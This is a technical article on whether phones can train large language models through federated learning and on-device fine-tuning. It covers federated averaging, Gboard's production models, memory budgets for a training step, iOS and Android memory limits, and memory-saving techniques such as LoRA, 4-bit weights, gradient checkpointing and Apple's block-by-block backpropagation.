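# Federated training of billion-parameter models on phones

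## Federated learning on phones and the size limit it has met

Federated learning trains one shared machine-learning model on data that stays on many separate devices. A server sends out the model, each device trains it briefly on its own data, and the server collects the changes and averages them into a new version. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced and named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because people's photos and typing are useful for training but private. The best-known use is still the phone keyboard, where it trains the models that suggest the next word.

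Those keyboard models have a few million parameters. Current large language models have billions, and phones can already run some of the smaller ones. Whether phones could also work together to train them depends a good deal on what counts as training.

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine its output. The gradient gives, for each parameter, how much the model's error would change if that parameter changed slightly, and a training step adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Pre-training starts from random parameter values and uses a very large general corpus. Fine-tuning adjusts an already trained model on a smaller, more specific dataset, and can leave nearly all of the parameters frozen, which pre-training cannot do.

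### Federated averaging

The standard algorithm works in rounds. The devices that hold data and take part are the clients, and one round goes like this:

1. The server picks a cohort, usually some hundreds or thousands of clients, from those available at that moment.
2. It sends each of them the current model, $w_t$.
3. Each client $k$ splits its $n_k$ training examples into small batches and takes one gradient step per batch, $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$. Here $\ell$ is the error on batch $b$, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.
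4. The client returns its locally trained model, $w_{t+1}^k$, or just the difference from the model it received.
5. The server takes the average, weighted by how many examples each client had:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{N}\, w_{t+1}^k, \qquad N = \sum_{k} n_k$$

Both sums are taken over the cohort, and a client with 800 sentences counts twice as much as one with 400. Then the next round begins. Training a production model takes several thousand rounds.

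If every client took a single step on all its data, averaging the results would be the same as taking one ordinary gradient step on the cohort's pooled data. McMahan and colleagues let the clients take many steps between averages because they expected uploads to be slow, at 1 MB per second or less, while a phone could process one person's small dataset so fast that computation was "essentially free" by comparison. In their experiments, the extra local work cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

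McMahan and colleagues tested whether averaging the parameters of separately trained networks gives a usable model. They trained two small digit-recognition networks, each on its own 600 images. The average was a bad model when the networks had started from different random values, but when they had started from the same values, it did clearly better on the full training set than either network alone. Federated averaging also uses a shared starting point, since every round starts all clients from the same $w_t$.

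All of this describes cross-device federated learning, where the clients are phones or similar devices, possibly millions of them, each with little data and liable to drop out. Cross-silo federated learning uses the same averaging among a few well-equipped institutions. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of hospitals pooling what they can learn from medical records and banks training fraud detectors. A hospital can buy a bigger server and leave it running all week, so a large model trained across five data centres is evidence about averaging but almost no evidence about what phones can do.

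### What has run in production

Most of the early published results come from Gboard, Google's keyboard. Yang, Andrew and colleagues (2018), in *Applied Federated Learning*, used the method to improve the keyboard's search suggestions. Hard, Rao and colleagues (2018), in *Federated learning for mobile keyboard prediction*, then trained a neural next-word model from scratch on users' phones. The model had 1.4 million parameters and a vocabulary of 10,000 words. A phone could take part only if it had at least 2 GB of memory available and was charging, idle and on an unmetered network. Each round ended after 100 to 500 clients had reported back. Training converged after 3,000 rounds, which took four to five days and used 600 million sentences from 1.5 million clients.

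At 1.4 million parameters, federated training on phones caused no measurable loss in quality compared with centralised training, where all the data is in one place. Google also trained the same network on a server, using 7.5 billion sentences logged from users who had agreed to share snippets. On held-out logs, the server model's first suggestion was right 16.5% of the time and the federated model's 16.4%. On text stored on the phones, the federated model did better, 15.8% to 15.0%, with error margins that just touch. Hard and colleagues attribute this lead to better data, since the logs held only truncated snippets from Google's own apps. They also acknowledge that the two runs used different variants of gradient descent, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training on phones.

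That figure may reflect the limits of running a model on a phone rather than of training one. A keyboard has to respond within about 20 milliseconds, on cheap phones as well as expensive ones, without draining the battery, so the model had to be small to run at all.

Five years later the models were only slightly larger. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports more than twenty deployed models, with 2.4, 4.4 or 6.4 million parameters for vocabularies of 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 words. Nearly all of the growth came from the tables that represent words. Each word takes 96 numbers, so a table of 10,000 words holds 960,000 parameters. The 2018 model used one table for both reading and predicting words, while the 2023 models used two separate, longer tables. The recurrent network between them stayed at roughly half a million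 parameters. The number of clients per round also grew, to 6,500, largely to provide formal privacy guarantees. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) lists similar sizes, from about a thousand to about 3 million parameters, for models that Google trained with secure aggregation, a protocol that shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates.

*Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (Paulik, Seigel and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that Apple first built to evaluate and tune software already on the device, and later extended to training neural networks. According to Daly and colleagues (2026), the system led to models for Siri's personalised speech recognition and for the QuickType keyboard.

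Huba, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta (*PAPAYA*, 2021) trained a next-word model of the same recurrent family on a population of nearly 100 million Android phones. Each phone reports when it finishes training, and the server updates the model once enough reports have arrived, rather than waiting for the slowest phone in a fixed round. With many phones training at once, this reached the target quality about five times faster than synchronised rounds. Each phone had at most four minutes to train. The main text gives no parameter count, but one of the paper's benchmarks assumes a 20 MB model, which would be 5 million parameters at the usual 32 bits each.

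### Twenty-one million parameters, in simulation

The most direct attempt to train larger models this way also came from Google. In *Scaling Language Model Size in Cross-Device Federated Learning*, Ro, Breiner and colleagues (2022) noted that earlier production language models had fewer than 4 million parameters, and they defined "large" as anything up to 25 million, at a time when GPT-3 already had 175 billion.

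The researchers compared three designs, which were the LSTM, a recurrent model used in keyboards; the Transformer, on which today's large language models build; and the Conformer, a Transformer with added convolution layers. Larger models performed better in all three designs, but they also required more data transfer. With 21 million parameters, each client had to download 84 MB and upload 84 MB in every round. The researchers combined three methods to reduce this traffic. Each client trained only about 40% of the parameters and left the rest frozen, with a different frozen part for each client and round. Clients sent their updates at 8 bits per number instead of 32. The researchers also pre-trained the model centrally on a corpus of digitised books, instead of starting from random values.

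The results below are from training for 10,000 rounds with 800 clients in each round. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, so lower is better. The upload figure is the total data uploaded from one of the 800 places in the cohort over the whole training run.

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Upload (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small LSTM | 4.7M | 34.80 | 188 |
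| Large LSTM | 18.8M | 30.83 | 752 |
| Large Transformer | 21.0M | 29.15 | 840 |
| Large Conformer | 20.2M | 29.06 | 808 |
| Transformer with economies | 21.0M | 30.83 | 84 |
| Conformer with economies | 20.2M | 30.37 | 81 |

Each client uploaded 40% of the parameters at a quarter of the bits, which cut upload tenfold. The Transformer's perplexity rose by about 1.7 points, which left it level with the large LSTM and still well ahead of the small one. Download did not shrink, because every client still needed the whole model. Halving the download precision to 16 bits halved the download size, but raised the reduced-upload Transformer's perplexity from 30.83 to 32.32.

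Ro and colleagues simulated all of this in software, using posts from the programming forum Stack Overflow grouped by username. No phone had to hold a 21-million-parameter model in memory or train it without overheating. Their results are good evidence that averaging and compression still work at that size, but they could not show whether real phones could have done the local training.

### The bound, and what it might mean

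*Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024), written by several of the people who built Google's system, puts the practical limit for training on phones at roughly 10 to 20 million parameters and attributes it to network and device constraints. For large models, it identifies the phone's memory and computing power as the main bottleneck. This reverses the 2016 position that computation was negligible, which held only for small models. The computation per sentence and the memory per training step both grow with the number of parameters.

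Daly and colleagues (2024) also considered training fewer parameters. LoRA, the most popular technique for doing this, freezes the original weights and trains a pair of thin matrices, called an adapter, beside each chosen weight matrix. They granted that such techniques could raise the size limit, but held that training models with billions of parameters "remains out of reach even when adopting parameter efficient training". An adapter reduces what the phone has to upload, but the phone must still run its data through the whole frozen model.

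How much weight should this carry? The number is a practitioners' estimate, and the paper offers no experiment or derivation for it. It also appears in an argument for a different design, in which phones upload encrypted data and sealed server hardware does the training. On the other hand, its authors knew the largest published system of this kind from the inside, with more than thirty launched keyboard models behind them, and their range is already generous next to the 6.4 million parameters of the biggest models that Xu and colleagues list. (Google has since built the server design, and by September 2026 had used it for models of up to 10 million parameters.)

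The size limit matters because developers want to train large models on user data, for which Daly and colleagues (2024) give four reasons. Real user instructions help teach a model to follow instructions, and they often contain private information. Data from a particular field, such as medicine or phone typing, adapts a general model to that field; in early typing experiments, large models without such data did not match models trained privately on user data. Good in-domain data can also help a model with a few billion parameters catch up with one several times its size, while being small enough to run on the phone. Finally, developers may have used up the public text on the web, and new text there increasingly comes from other models.

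In *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model to a typical user's data on an iPhone 17 Pro within one battery charge. The model is 150 times the size of the upper end of the bound. This result does not refute the claim, because "out of reach" can mean at least four different things.

Whether a single training step fits on a phone depends mostly on memory, since the operating system ends any process that uses too much. A step that exceeds the limit even slightly fails completely.

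The second question is whether a whole run can finish, since a step that fits may still be so slow, or heat the phone so much, that thousands of them are impractical. The iPhone result answers the first two questions only for one recent, expensive phone training a small adapter. A run that may use up to a full battery charge also requires much more of a phone than the four minutes Meta allowed its clients.

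Federated learning needs thousands of phones to return updates that can be averaged into a better shared model, even though the phones differ in age, hold different people's text, and often drop out or never qualify to take part. Adapting a model to its owner on a single phone is personalisation, which involves no averaging.

Federated training matched centralised training for the 1.4-million-parameter keyboard model of 2018, but the server in that comparison had only snippets to learn from. Matching a server trained on the same text as the phones would be harder, and adding privacy noise, which the 2018 model did not use, would make it harder still.

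Feasibility can also depend on the kind of training. Training an adapter may be feasible where full fine-tuning is not, and pre-training is harder than either. The 2018 keyboard model was trained on 600 million sentences, or perhaps six billion words at a generous ten words per sentence. Large models are pre-trained on trillions of tokens, and a model a thousand times larger than the keyboard model needs roughly a thousand times as much computation per token.

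## Where the memory goes in one training step, and how much a phone allows

A training step has three parts. In the forward pass, the model processes a piece of text layer by layer, predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) and computes the loss, a number that measures its error. The backward pass, or backpropagation, goes through the layers in reverse and computes the gradient. The optimiser then uses the gradient to change the parameters. Memory use rises and falls during the step, and the phone must allow enough memory for the peak.

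$$M_{\text{peak}} = \max_t\,\big[\,W + G(t) + O + A(t) + B(t)\,\big]$$

Here $W$ is the memory for weights, $G$ for gradients, $O$ for optimiser state, $A$ for activations and $B$ for working buffers, and $t$ is time within the step. Summing each term's maximum somewhat overestimates the peak, because activations are freed as gradients accumulate.

### The five terms

The weights are the model's parameters. The forward and backward passes both multiply by them, so an ordinary training program keeps them in memory throughout. Their size depends on the number of parameters and the bits used for each, not on the length of the text.

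The backward pass produces one gradient value for each parameter being trained, but frozen parameters don't need one. The program can discard the gradient values once the optimiser has used them.

Plain gradient descent, which clients use in federated averaging, stores no extra values between steps. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, has to store two running averages between steps for each trained parameter, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square. It uses them to set a separate step size for each parameter.

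Activations are the intermediate results of the forward pass. The backward pass uses them to compute gradients, so the phone keeps them in memory until the forward pass ends, then can free them in reverse order during the backward pass. The memory they take grows with the model's depth and width, and with the number of tokens in the step, which is the batch size times the sequence length. Eight texts of 128 tokens therefore take about as much activation memory as one text of 1,024, unless the phone processes them one at a time and adds up the gradients.

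Memory for attention, the part of a Transformer that relates each token to the others, can grow faster than the sequence length. A simple implementation stores a table with a score for every pair of tokens, so doubling the length quadruples the table's size. *MobileFineTuner* (Geng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a software framework for training language models on phones, avoids storing the full table by computing one row at a time and recomputing each row in the backward pass.

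Working buffers are scratch space. The largest one often comes at the end of the forward pass, where the model scores every token in its vocabulary at every position in the text. Google's Gemma 3 models have a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, so a 1,024-token text produces 268 million scores. At 32 bits each, they fill 1.1 GB, and their gradients can take another 1.1 GB. This buffer is why Geng and colleagues needed more memory-saving measures for a Gemma 3 model with 270 million parameters than for a Qwen2.5 model with 500 million. *Memory-Efficient Backpropagation for Fine-Tuning LLMs on Resource-Constrained Mobile Devices* (Song and Tang, 2025) measured a 1.5-billion-parameter model layer by layer on an iPhone and also found that memory use peaked at the final layer and the loss.

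### A model with 3 billion parameters

Large models usually train in mixed precision. The two passes use 16-bit numbers, but the optimiser also keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights, because a single update is often too small to register in a 16-bit number. Training every parameter of a 3-billion-parameter model with Adam then takes:

| Held in memory | Bytes per parameter | Total |
|---|---|---|
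| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 6 GB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 6 GB |
| Master copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 12 GB |
| Adam's average of the gradient, 32-bit | 4 | 12 GB |
| Adam's average of its square, 32-bit | 4 | 12 GB |
| Sum before activations and buffers | 16 | 48 GB |

Geng and colleagues cite the same rule of thumb of 16 GB per billion parameters and compare it with the 4 to 16 GB installed in typical phones of 2025. Dropping Adam and the master copy would leave 4 bytes per parameter, but a 3-billion-parameter model would still need 12 GB, the total memory of an iPhone 17 Pro. Rounding would also erase many of the updates.

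Quantisation, which stores weights at lower precision, shrinks the first row. In the 4-bit format that Geyko and colleagues used, each group of 64 weights shares a scale and an offset, from which the program reconstructs approximate values. If these take 16 bits each, they add half a bit per weight, and 3 billion weights at 4.5 bits come to about 1.7 GB. But a 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so a small update would usually round back to the old value. Training a quantised model on a phone therefore normally means freezing its weights and training a LoRA adapter. The adapter that Song and Tang attached to a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model has 15 million parameters, which take 240 MB even at the full 16 bytes each.

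Weights, gradients and optimiser records can all fit within 2 GB, but adding activations takes the total past that for all but very short texts. Geyko and colleagues trained adapters on SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits, with one text per step. With all activations kept in memory, usage peaked at 2.3 GB for 32 tokens, 3.3 GB for 128 and 4.7 GB for 256. At 512 tokens, iOS ended the process during the first backward pass.

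Those figures fit a straight line of about 10.4 MB per token plus a fixed 2 GB. Extrapolated to 1,024 tokens, the line gives 12.6 GB. This is fairly consistent with another of their measurements, in which the activations inside each of the model's 36 blocks took about 282 MB at 1,024 tokens, or 10.2 GB in total. With gradient checkpointing, which stores only some activations and recomputes the others, the same 1,024-token step peaked at 4.1 GB.

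Running a model takes far less memory than training it. Once a layer has used the previous layer's results, the program can overwrite most of them, because no backward pass will use them. For each token of context, it keeps a small set of attention values, called the key-value cache, which takes roughly 0.1 MB per token or less in recent models of this size. For SmolLM3, 1,024 tokens of context add about 0.1 GB to inference and about 10 GB to training without checkpointing, so a phone that runs the model easily may have far too little memory to train it.

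Even much smaller models can run out of memory. Geng and colleagues trained adapters for four models of 124 to 500 million parameters on two Huawei phones with 8 GB of memory, using batches of eight 256-token texts. None of the four could finish training on either phone without at least one memory-saving measure, although the weights of the smallest, a version of GPT-2, take up only about half a gigabyte at 32 bits. All four could finish training without such measures on a phone with 16 GB.

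### What iOS and Android allow

A phone's installed memory is a poor guide to how much an app may use. Apple does not specify how much memory iOS allows a single process, so Geyko and colleagues tested the limit on an iPhone 17 Pro. They trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, in configurations that used more and more memory until iOS ended the process. The most memory-intensive run that iOS did not end peaked at 5.7 GB, which puts the limit near 6 GB, half of the installed 12 GB.

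Their app also had an entitlement, a special permission that raises the memory limit. Without it, iOS ended the training of the 3-billion-parameter model at 750 tokens. If that run used checkpointing, interpolating between their measurements gives a peak memory use of about 3.6 GB, so the ordinary limit may be near that.

With checkpointing, the 8-billion-parameter model could train on up to 256 tokens, using 5.6 GB of memory, but iOS ended the process at 512 tokens. Each training example was a user's product review with up to four of the same user's earlier reviews as context, and only 0.3% of the examples fit into 256 tokens. For this phone and software, the largest practical model is between 3 and 8 billion parameters, even with a tiny adapter and 4-bit weights.

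Android has long ended processes when the phone as a whole ran short of memory. Android 17, released in 2026, added a fixed limit for each app. As Google's *Preparing your app for broader memory limits* explains, the limits started on Google's own Pixel phones, and other manufacturers are to adopt them over the following year. Google's *Memory Limiter*, the technical documentation, gives these standard values (a GiB is about 7% more than a GB):

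| Installed memory | App visible on screen | App not visible |
|---|---|---|
| 4 GB | 2 GiB | 1 GiB |
| 6 GB | 4 GiB | 2 GiB |
| 8 GB | 5 GiB | 3 GiB |
| 12 GB | 8 GiB | 4 GiB |
| 16 GB | 10 GiB | 5 GiB |

When the app reaches 90% of its memory limit, Android starts to slow it down and compress or remove parts of its memory. If that does not keep the app under the full limit, Android ends the process.

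On a phone with 12 GB installed, a visible Android app can use more memory than Geyko and colleagues found available on the iPhone. The right-hand column matters more for federated learning, which runs while the phone is idle. Its limits apply even to a foreground service, Android's usual way to keep a long task running behind other apps. If the 4.1 GB training step of the 3-billion-parameter model needed the same memory on Android, it would fit on an 8 GB phone while the app was on screen. With the app off screen, it would be right at the limit of a 12 GB phone.

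The comparison is rough because the two systems may not count the same memory. Android counts anonymous memory, the term Google's *About memory management* uses for data with no file behind it, plus whatever the system has compressed to save space. It leaves out file-backed memory and memory private to the graphics processor. A training program could keep its frozen weights out of the count by reading them directly from a file, since Android can drop those pages and read them again later. Activations and gradients in ordinary memory would still count in full.

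Android also exempts its default service for running models on the device from these limits, but it does not exempt ordinary apps. The service is therefore allowed to use more memory to run a model than an ordinary app can use to train one.

Stricter memory thresholds will apply to apps in Google's store from February 2027. The Next Web (2026) reports that an app on an 8 GB phone may use 2.25 GB in the foreground and 1.5 GB in the background or in a service. For 4 GB phones, MobileSyrup lists 2 GB and 1 GB. The store may recommend an app less and restrict new versions of it if it exceeds these thresholds, but exceeding them does not itself end a process. According to Techzine's *Google Play sets limits on Android apps' memory usage*, the assessment uses the 90th percentile of memory use over 28 days. An app that trains only occasionally might therefore pass even if its training steps exceed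 the thresholds.

### Why 1 GB is the target for background training

Song and Tang, who work at Apple, aimed to keep memory use during training below about 1 GB, far less than the 6 GB that Geyko and colleagues could use. They aimed this low because training on a phone typically runs in the background, where the operating system allows less memory. They took the 1 GB figure from PocketLLM, an earlier study of fine-tuning on phones, so it is a researchers' rule of thumb, not a published iOS limit. It matches Android's limit for an app that isn't on screen on a 4 GB phone, but Google set that limit later. For recent expensive phones, 1 GB is probably stricter than necessary, at least on Android.

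On an iPhone 15 Pro Max with 8 GB of memory, Song and Tang reduced the memory needed for a training step of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 662 MB, using one text of 256 tokens. This is less than the size of the model's 4-bit weights because their program loads weights from storage only when it needs them. A 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model needed 1,029 MB, slightly over the target. Memory use also grows with text length. A 1.5-billion-parameter model needed 460 MB at 256 tokens and 994 MB at 1,024.

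Background training is limited by access to the graphics processor as well as by memory. On the iPhone 17 Pro that Geyko and colleagues tested, an ordinary background task lost that access within seconds of the app leaving the screen, so their training had to run in the foreground with the display on. A program that meets the 1 GB target may still have to train without the graphics processor, the fastest hardware for the job, when it runs in the background.

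All these phone results for billion-parameter models come from training adapters. At 16 bytes per parameter, 1 GB is enough to train every parameter of a model with about 60 million, with nothing left for activations. Plain gradient descent at 32 bits needs 8 bytes per parameter, which would double that number. In 2024, Daly, Eichner and colleagues put the practical limit for full training in the background on ordinary phones at 10 to 20 million parameters. At 16 bytes each, those take 160 to 320 MB before activations and buffers, so the estimate is within a small factor of what memory alone would allow.

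## Fitting exact backpropagation into a phone's memory

Training every parameter of a 3-billion-parameter model takes about 48 GB, not counting activations, but an iPhone app can use only about 6 GB. Three techniques from server training close most of that gap while keeping backpropagation exact. The gradient is exact only for the parameters being trained, given the model as the phone stores it. For example, the phone may train a small adapter on top of coarsely rounded weights, and backpropagation then computes the adapter's true gradient for that rounded model.

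### LoRA: training an adapter beside the weights

Take one linear layer of the model. Its input $X$ has one row for each of the $N$ tokens in the step, and its frozen weight matrix $W$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, $A$ with $r$ columns and $B$ with $r$ rows:

$$Y = X(W + AB)$$

The number $r$, called the rank, is often 8 or 16. (Many papers put the input on the other side and write $W + BA$.) A 2,048 by 2,048 matrix has 4.2 million entries, while the two thin matrices at rank 8 have 32,768 together, less than 1% as many. Only the thin matrices need gradients, a master copy and Adam's running averages. Those items made up 42 GB of the 48 GB total, but for an adapter they take a few hundred megabytes at most.

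*CARE-LoRA* (2026) writes out the gradients for such a layer. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the output $Y$, which arrives from the layer above. Then

$$\nabla_B = (XA)^\top G, \qquad \nabla_A = X^\top G B^\top, \qquad \nabla_X = G(W + AB)^\top$$

Backpropagating to the layer below requires $\nabla_X$, and computing it uses all of $W$, so the phone needs the frozen weights in the backward pass as well as the forward pass. Computing $\nabla_A$ requires the full-width input $X$, so the phone also has to keep or recompute the input of every layer with an adapter. LoRA nearly eliminates gradient and optimiser memory, but most of the activation memory remains.

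LoRA also reduces computation by less than it reduces the number of trained parameters. According to *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think* (2025), full training needs three large multiplications of equal size per layer, for the output, the gradient of the input and the gradient of the weights. Freezing $W$ removes only the last, a third of the arithmetic. When Geyko and colleagues timed a 250-token step on the iPhone 17 Pro, the adapter's calculations and update took about 4% of the time, and nearly all the rest went on the frozen model.

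Larger adapters use more memory. Training the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 peaked at 4.2 GB with rank-8 adapters on two of the seven weight matrices in each block, and at 5.6 GB with rank-64 adapters on all seven, which is close to the point where iOS ends the process. Attaching adapters to only the last 6 of the 36 blocks made training much faster, because the backward pass can stop at the earliest block with an adapter. But it reduced peak memory by just 6%, since the frozen weights and stored activations of the other blocks stayed in memory.

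### 4-bit weights in both directions

Quantisation shrinks the frozen weights of a 3-billion-parameter model from 6 GB to about 1.7 GB, while the adapter stays at higher precision. This combination is called QLoRA.

Quantization complicates the backward pass, which needs its own routine for reading the same stored weights as the forward pass. The groups of 64 weights that share a scale and an offset run along the layer's input dimension. The forward pass sums along that dimension, so it can add up 64 products of inputs and 4-bit codes and apply the scale once. The backward pass multiplies by the transpose of $W$ and sums along the output dimension, where each weight has a different scale.

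Most software for running models on phones lacks a routine that runs the backward pass directly on quantised weights. In August 2026, Geyko and colleagues examined the source code of eleven runtimes, the programs that execute a model. Six had no backward pass for quantised weights, and three first expanded the weights to ordinary numbers. Apple's framework, MLX, had a fast routine, but it was faulty and no other part of the program called it, so they repaired it. Expanding each matrix instead made the backward pass 12 to 44% slower than the repaired routine and added 1.1 to 1.5 GB to peak memory, almost as much as the 4-bit weights themselves take up.

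### Checkpointing, and how often to do it

The remaining memory holds activations. With gradient checkpointing, the program saves only the inputs to certain blocks during the forward pass and discards the activations computed inside them. During the backward pass, it recomputes the discarded activations from the nearest saved input, uses them and then frees them. The recomputed values match the discarded ones, so the gradient stays the same.

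Someone still has to decide how far apart the checkpoints should be. With $L$ blocks and a checkpoint every $K$ blocks, the phone holds $L/K$ checkpoints, plus the internal activations of the $K$ blocks it is currently working through. Geyko and colleagues model the peak as

$$M(K) = \frac{aL}{K} + bK + c$$

The constants were fitted to memory measurements for SmolLM3 at 1,024 tokens with five different checkpoint spacings. They are 8.1 MB per checkpoint ($a$), 282 MB for the inside of one block ($b$), and 3.61 GB for everything else ($c$). The fit is within 3 MB of every measurement.

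The minimum is at $K = \sqrt{aL/b}$, which is almost exactly 1 here, so the best choice is a checkpoint at every block. In their 2016 paper on checkpointing deep networks, Chen and colleagues derived a spacing of $\sqrt{L}$, or 6 for this model, by assuming that all layers take equal memory. In this Transformer, however, the inside of a block takes about 35 times as much memory as its input. Under the fitted formula, memory would peak at 4.2 GB for single blocks, 5.4 GB for groups of six, and 6.2 GB for groups of nine. iOS ended every run that used groups of nine or more.

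The table gives peak memory in GB for the two models Geyko and colleagues tested, both with 4-bit weights and one text per step. "Killed" marks the shortest text tested at which iOS ended the process.

| Model | Checkpoints | 32 tokens | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3, 3 billion | none | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 4.7 | killed | – |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion | every block | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
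| Qwen3, 8 billion | none | 5.7 | killed | – | – | – | – |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | every block | 4.7 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 5.6 | killed | – |

For the smaller model, checkpointing reduces memory use by 22% at 32 tokens and 47% at 256, and it makes 1,024 tokens possible. The product reviews in these tests required the extra length because, with their context, 89% were longer than 512 tokens and 92% fit within 1,024.

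Checkpointing runs every block forward twice, and throughput drops to between 77 and 85% of its level without checkpoints. It also cancels LoRA's savings in arithmetic, because a layer with both an adapter and a checkpoint needs three large multiplications per step, as many as full training without checkpoints.

Checkpointing saves much less memory for the 8-billion-parameter model. Its 4-bit weights alone take up roughly 4.6 GB, so at 32 tokens there is almost nothing else in memory to remove. Reducing memory use further requires taking the weights out of memory too.

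### Apple's method: one block in memory at a time

Song and Tang published such a method, called memory-efficient backpropagation (MeBP), in October 2025. Before training, they compress all frozen weights to 4 bits, including the embedding tables, and divide the model into blocks. Each Transformer layer is a block, and so are the final layer and the loss calculation. They then compile one program for each block's forward pass and another for its backward pass.

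The backward program has to compute the gradient for its own block without access to the rest of the model. Suppose the block turns $x$ into $y$, and the next block has already supplied $g$, the gradient of the loss with respect to $y$. Song and Tang multiply $g$ and $y$ element by element and add up the results to get a single number, $s = \sum g \odot y$, with $g$ held fixed. By the chain rule, the derivative of $s$ with respect to $x$ equals the derivative of the loss with respect to $x$. Ordinary automatic differentiation of $s$ therefore gives the exact gradient to pass to the previous block, along with the gradient for this block's adapter.

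On the phone, training then works as follows:

1. At the start, the app memory-maps the compressed weights. The operating system treats the file as if it were in memory, but reads a piece from storage only when the program uses it.
2. In the forward pass, the program takes the blocks in order. For each one it loads and decompresses the weights, loads the previous checkpoint, runs the block and saves the output as a new checkpoint in a memory-mapped file.
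3. In the backward pass, it takes the blocks in reverse. It loads and decompresses each block's weights a second time, recomputes the inside of the block from the checkpoint, computes the gradients and deletes the checkpoint.
4. The optimiser updates the adapter. The adapter and its gradients stay in memory throughout and take some tens of megabytes. Adam's running averages can go to storage as well.

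Most of the saving comes from the weights. A checkpoint for 256 tokens takes about 2 MB by the fitted figure for SmolLM3, so keeping all 36 in memory would use only about 70 MB.

Song and Tang measured single training steps on an iPhone 15 Pro Max with one text of 256 tokens, and averaged over ten repetitions:

| Model | Adapter parameters | Seconds per step | Peak memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
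| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 4.4M | 3.9 | 320 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 6.5M | 9.5 | 569 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 9.2M | 9.1 | 460 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 15.0M | 18.0 | 662 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 14.9M | 28.6 | 1,029 |

Only the largest of the five models needs more than 1 GB of memory, the limit the paper's abstract gives for all of them. The Gemma model with 1 billion parameters needs more memory than the Qwen model with 1.5 billion, probably because Gemma has a very large vocabulary.

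At 256 tokens, SmolLM3 used 2.4 GB with ordinary checkpointing, while the Qwen model of similar size used 0.66 GB with MeBP. The difference of about 1.8 GB is close to the size of the 4-bit weights, as expected if the weights are no longer in memory. The MeBP step was much slower, taking 18 seconds, whereas Geyko and colleagues needed 3.6 seconds for a 250-token step even before they repaired the backward routine. It is hard to tell how much of that gap comes from MeBP itself, because their phone was two generations newer and had dedicated matrix hardware. Decompression alone took 32 to 43% of MeBP's forward pass and 13 to 24% of its backward pass. Song and Tang note that software that computes directly with 4-bit weights could skip decompression.

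These measurements cover individual steps. Song and Tang used a separate simulation on a server to test whether the models learn and to compare MeBP with training that uses only forward passes.

In *Memory-Efficient Structured Backpropagation for On-Device LLM Fine-Tuning*, Park, Hong and colleagues (2026) reduced memory further by deriving the backward pass by hand and recomputing the adapter's intermediate product, $XA$, instead of storing it. They report that peak memory for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model fell from 361 to 136 MB. Because $XA$ has only $r$ columns, it takes up little memory, so most of the saving presumably comes from other intermediate results that automatic differentiation would have kept and the hand-written version can free early. Their measurements, on an iPhone 17 Pro, also cover single steps.

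### Android phones

Geng and colleagues ran complete training jobs on commercial Android phones with MobileFineTuner, their C++ framework, which so far uses only the phone's main processor. Besides checkpointing and row-by-row attention, it can split a batch into smaller pieces and add up their gradients. It can also shard the parameters, which means dividing the model into segments, loading the segment used in the current calculation and moving inactive ones to storage. This is similar to Apple's loading of weights on demand.

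On the two 8 GB Huawei phones, row-by-row attention was enough for the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, but the 355-million GPT-2 and the 500-million Qwen2.5 also required checkpointing. The 270-million Gemma 3 ran only with all four memory-saving measures on.

The largest model in these tests was Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, trained on an iQOO 15 with 16 GB of memory. On four question-answering datasets, with batches of eight 128-token texts, memory use peaked at 8.2 to 9.0 GB. MeBP trained an adapter for the same model in 0.57 GB, although with a quarter as many tokens per step. The four memory-saving measures do not include quantisation, and the weights alone take up 4 GB at 32 bits, the precision Geng and colleagues used in a comparison with other frameworks. Under Android 17's limits, a 16 GB phone would probably have enough memory for this job with the app on screen, but not in the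 background.

Training on the phone produced a model nearly as accurate as ordinary server training did. After fine-tuning on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the 1-billion-parameter model answered 77.0% of questions correctly, against 77.5% for the same recipe in PyTorch, the standard server framework. Fine-tuning took 178 hours on the phone. Geng and colleagues also built a health assistant on the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. 28 students used it for three months, and it trained on each student's own phone.

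### Phones with unequal memory

All of these methods fit one model onto one phone. A federated server has to deal with thousands of phones that have different amounts of memory, some of it taken by other apps. Tam, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *FedHybrid*, had the server draw up a memory plan for each group of similar phones. For every stored activation, the plan chooses between recomputing it and compressing it. The choice depends on a score:

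$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{memory freed} \times \text{time it stays free}}{\text{time to discard it} + \text{time to restore it}}$$

Compression scored better than recomputation for the results of convolutions and matrix multiplications, which are slow to recompute. A third option, moving activations to storage, scored lowest for every activation compared. Phone storage handles requests from all apps in a single queue. This could also be a concern for MeBP, though MeBP mostly reads weights and writes only small checkpoints.

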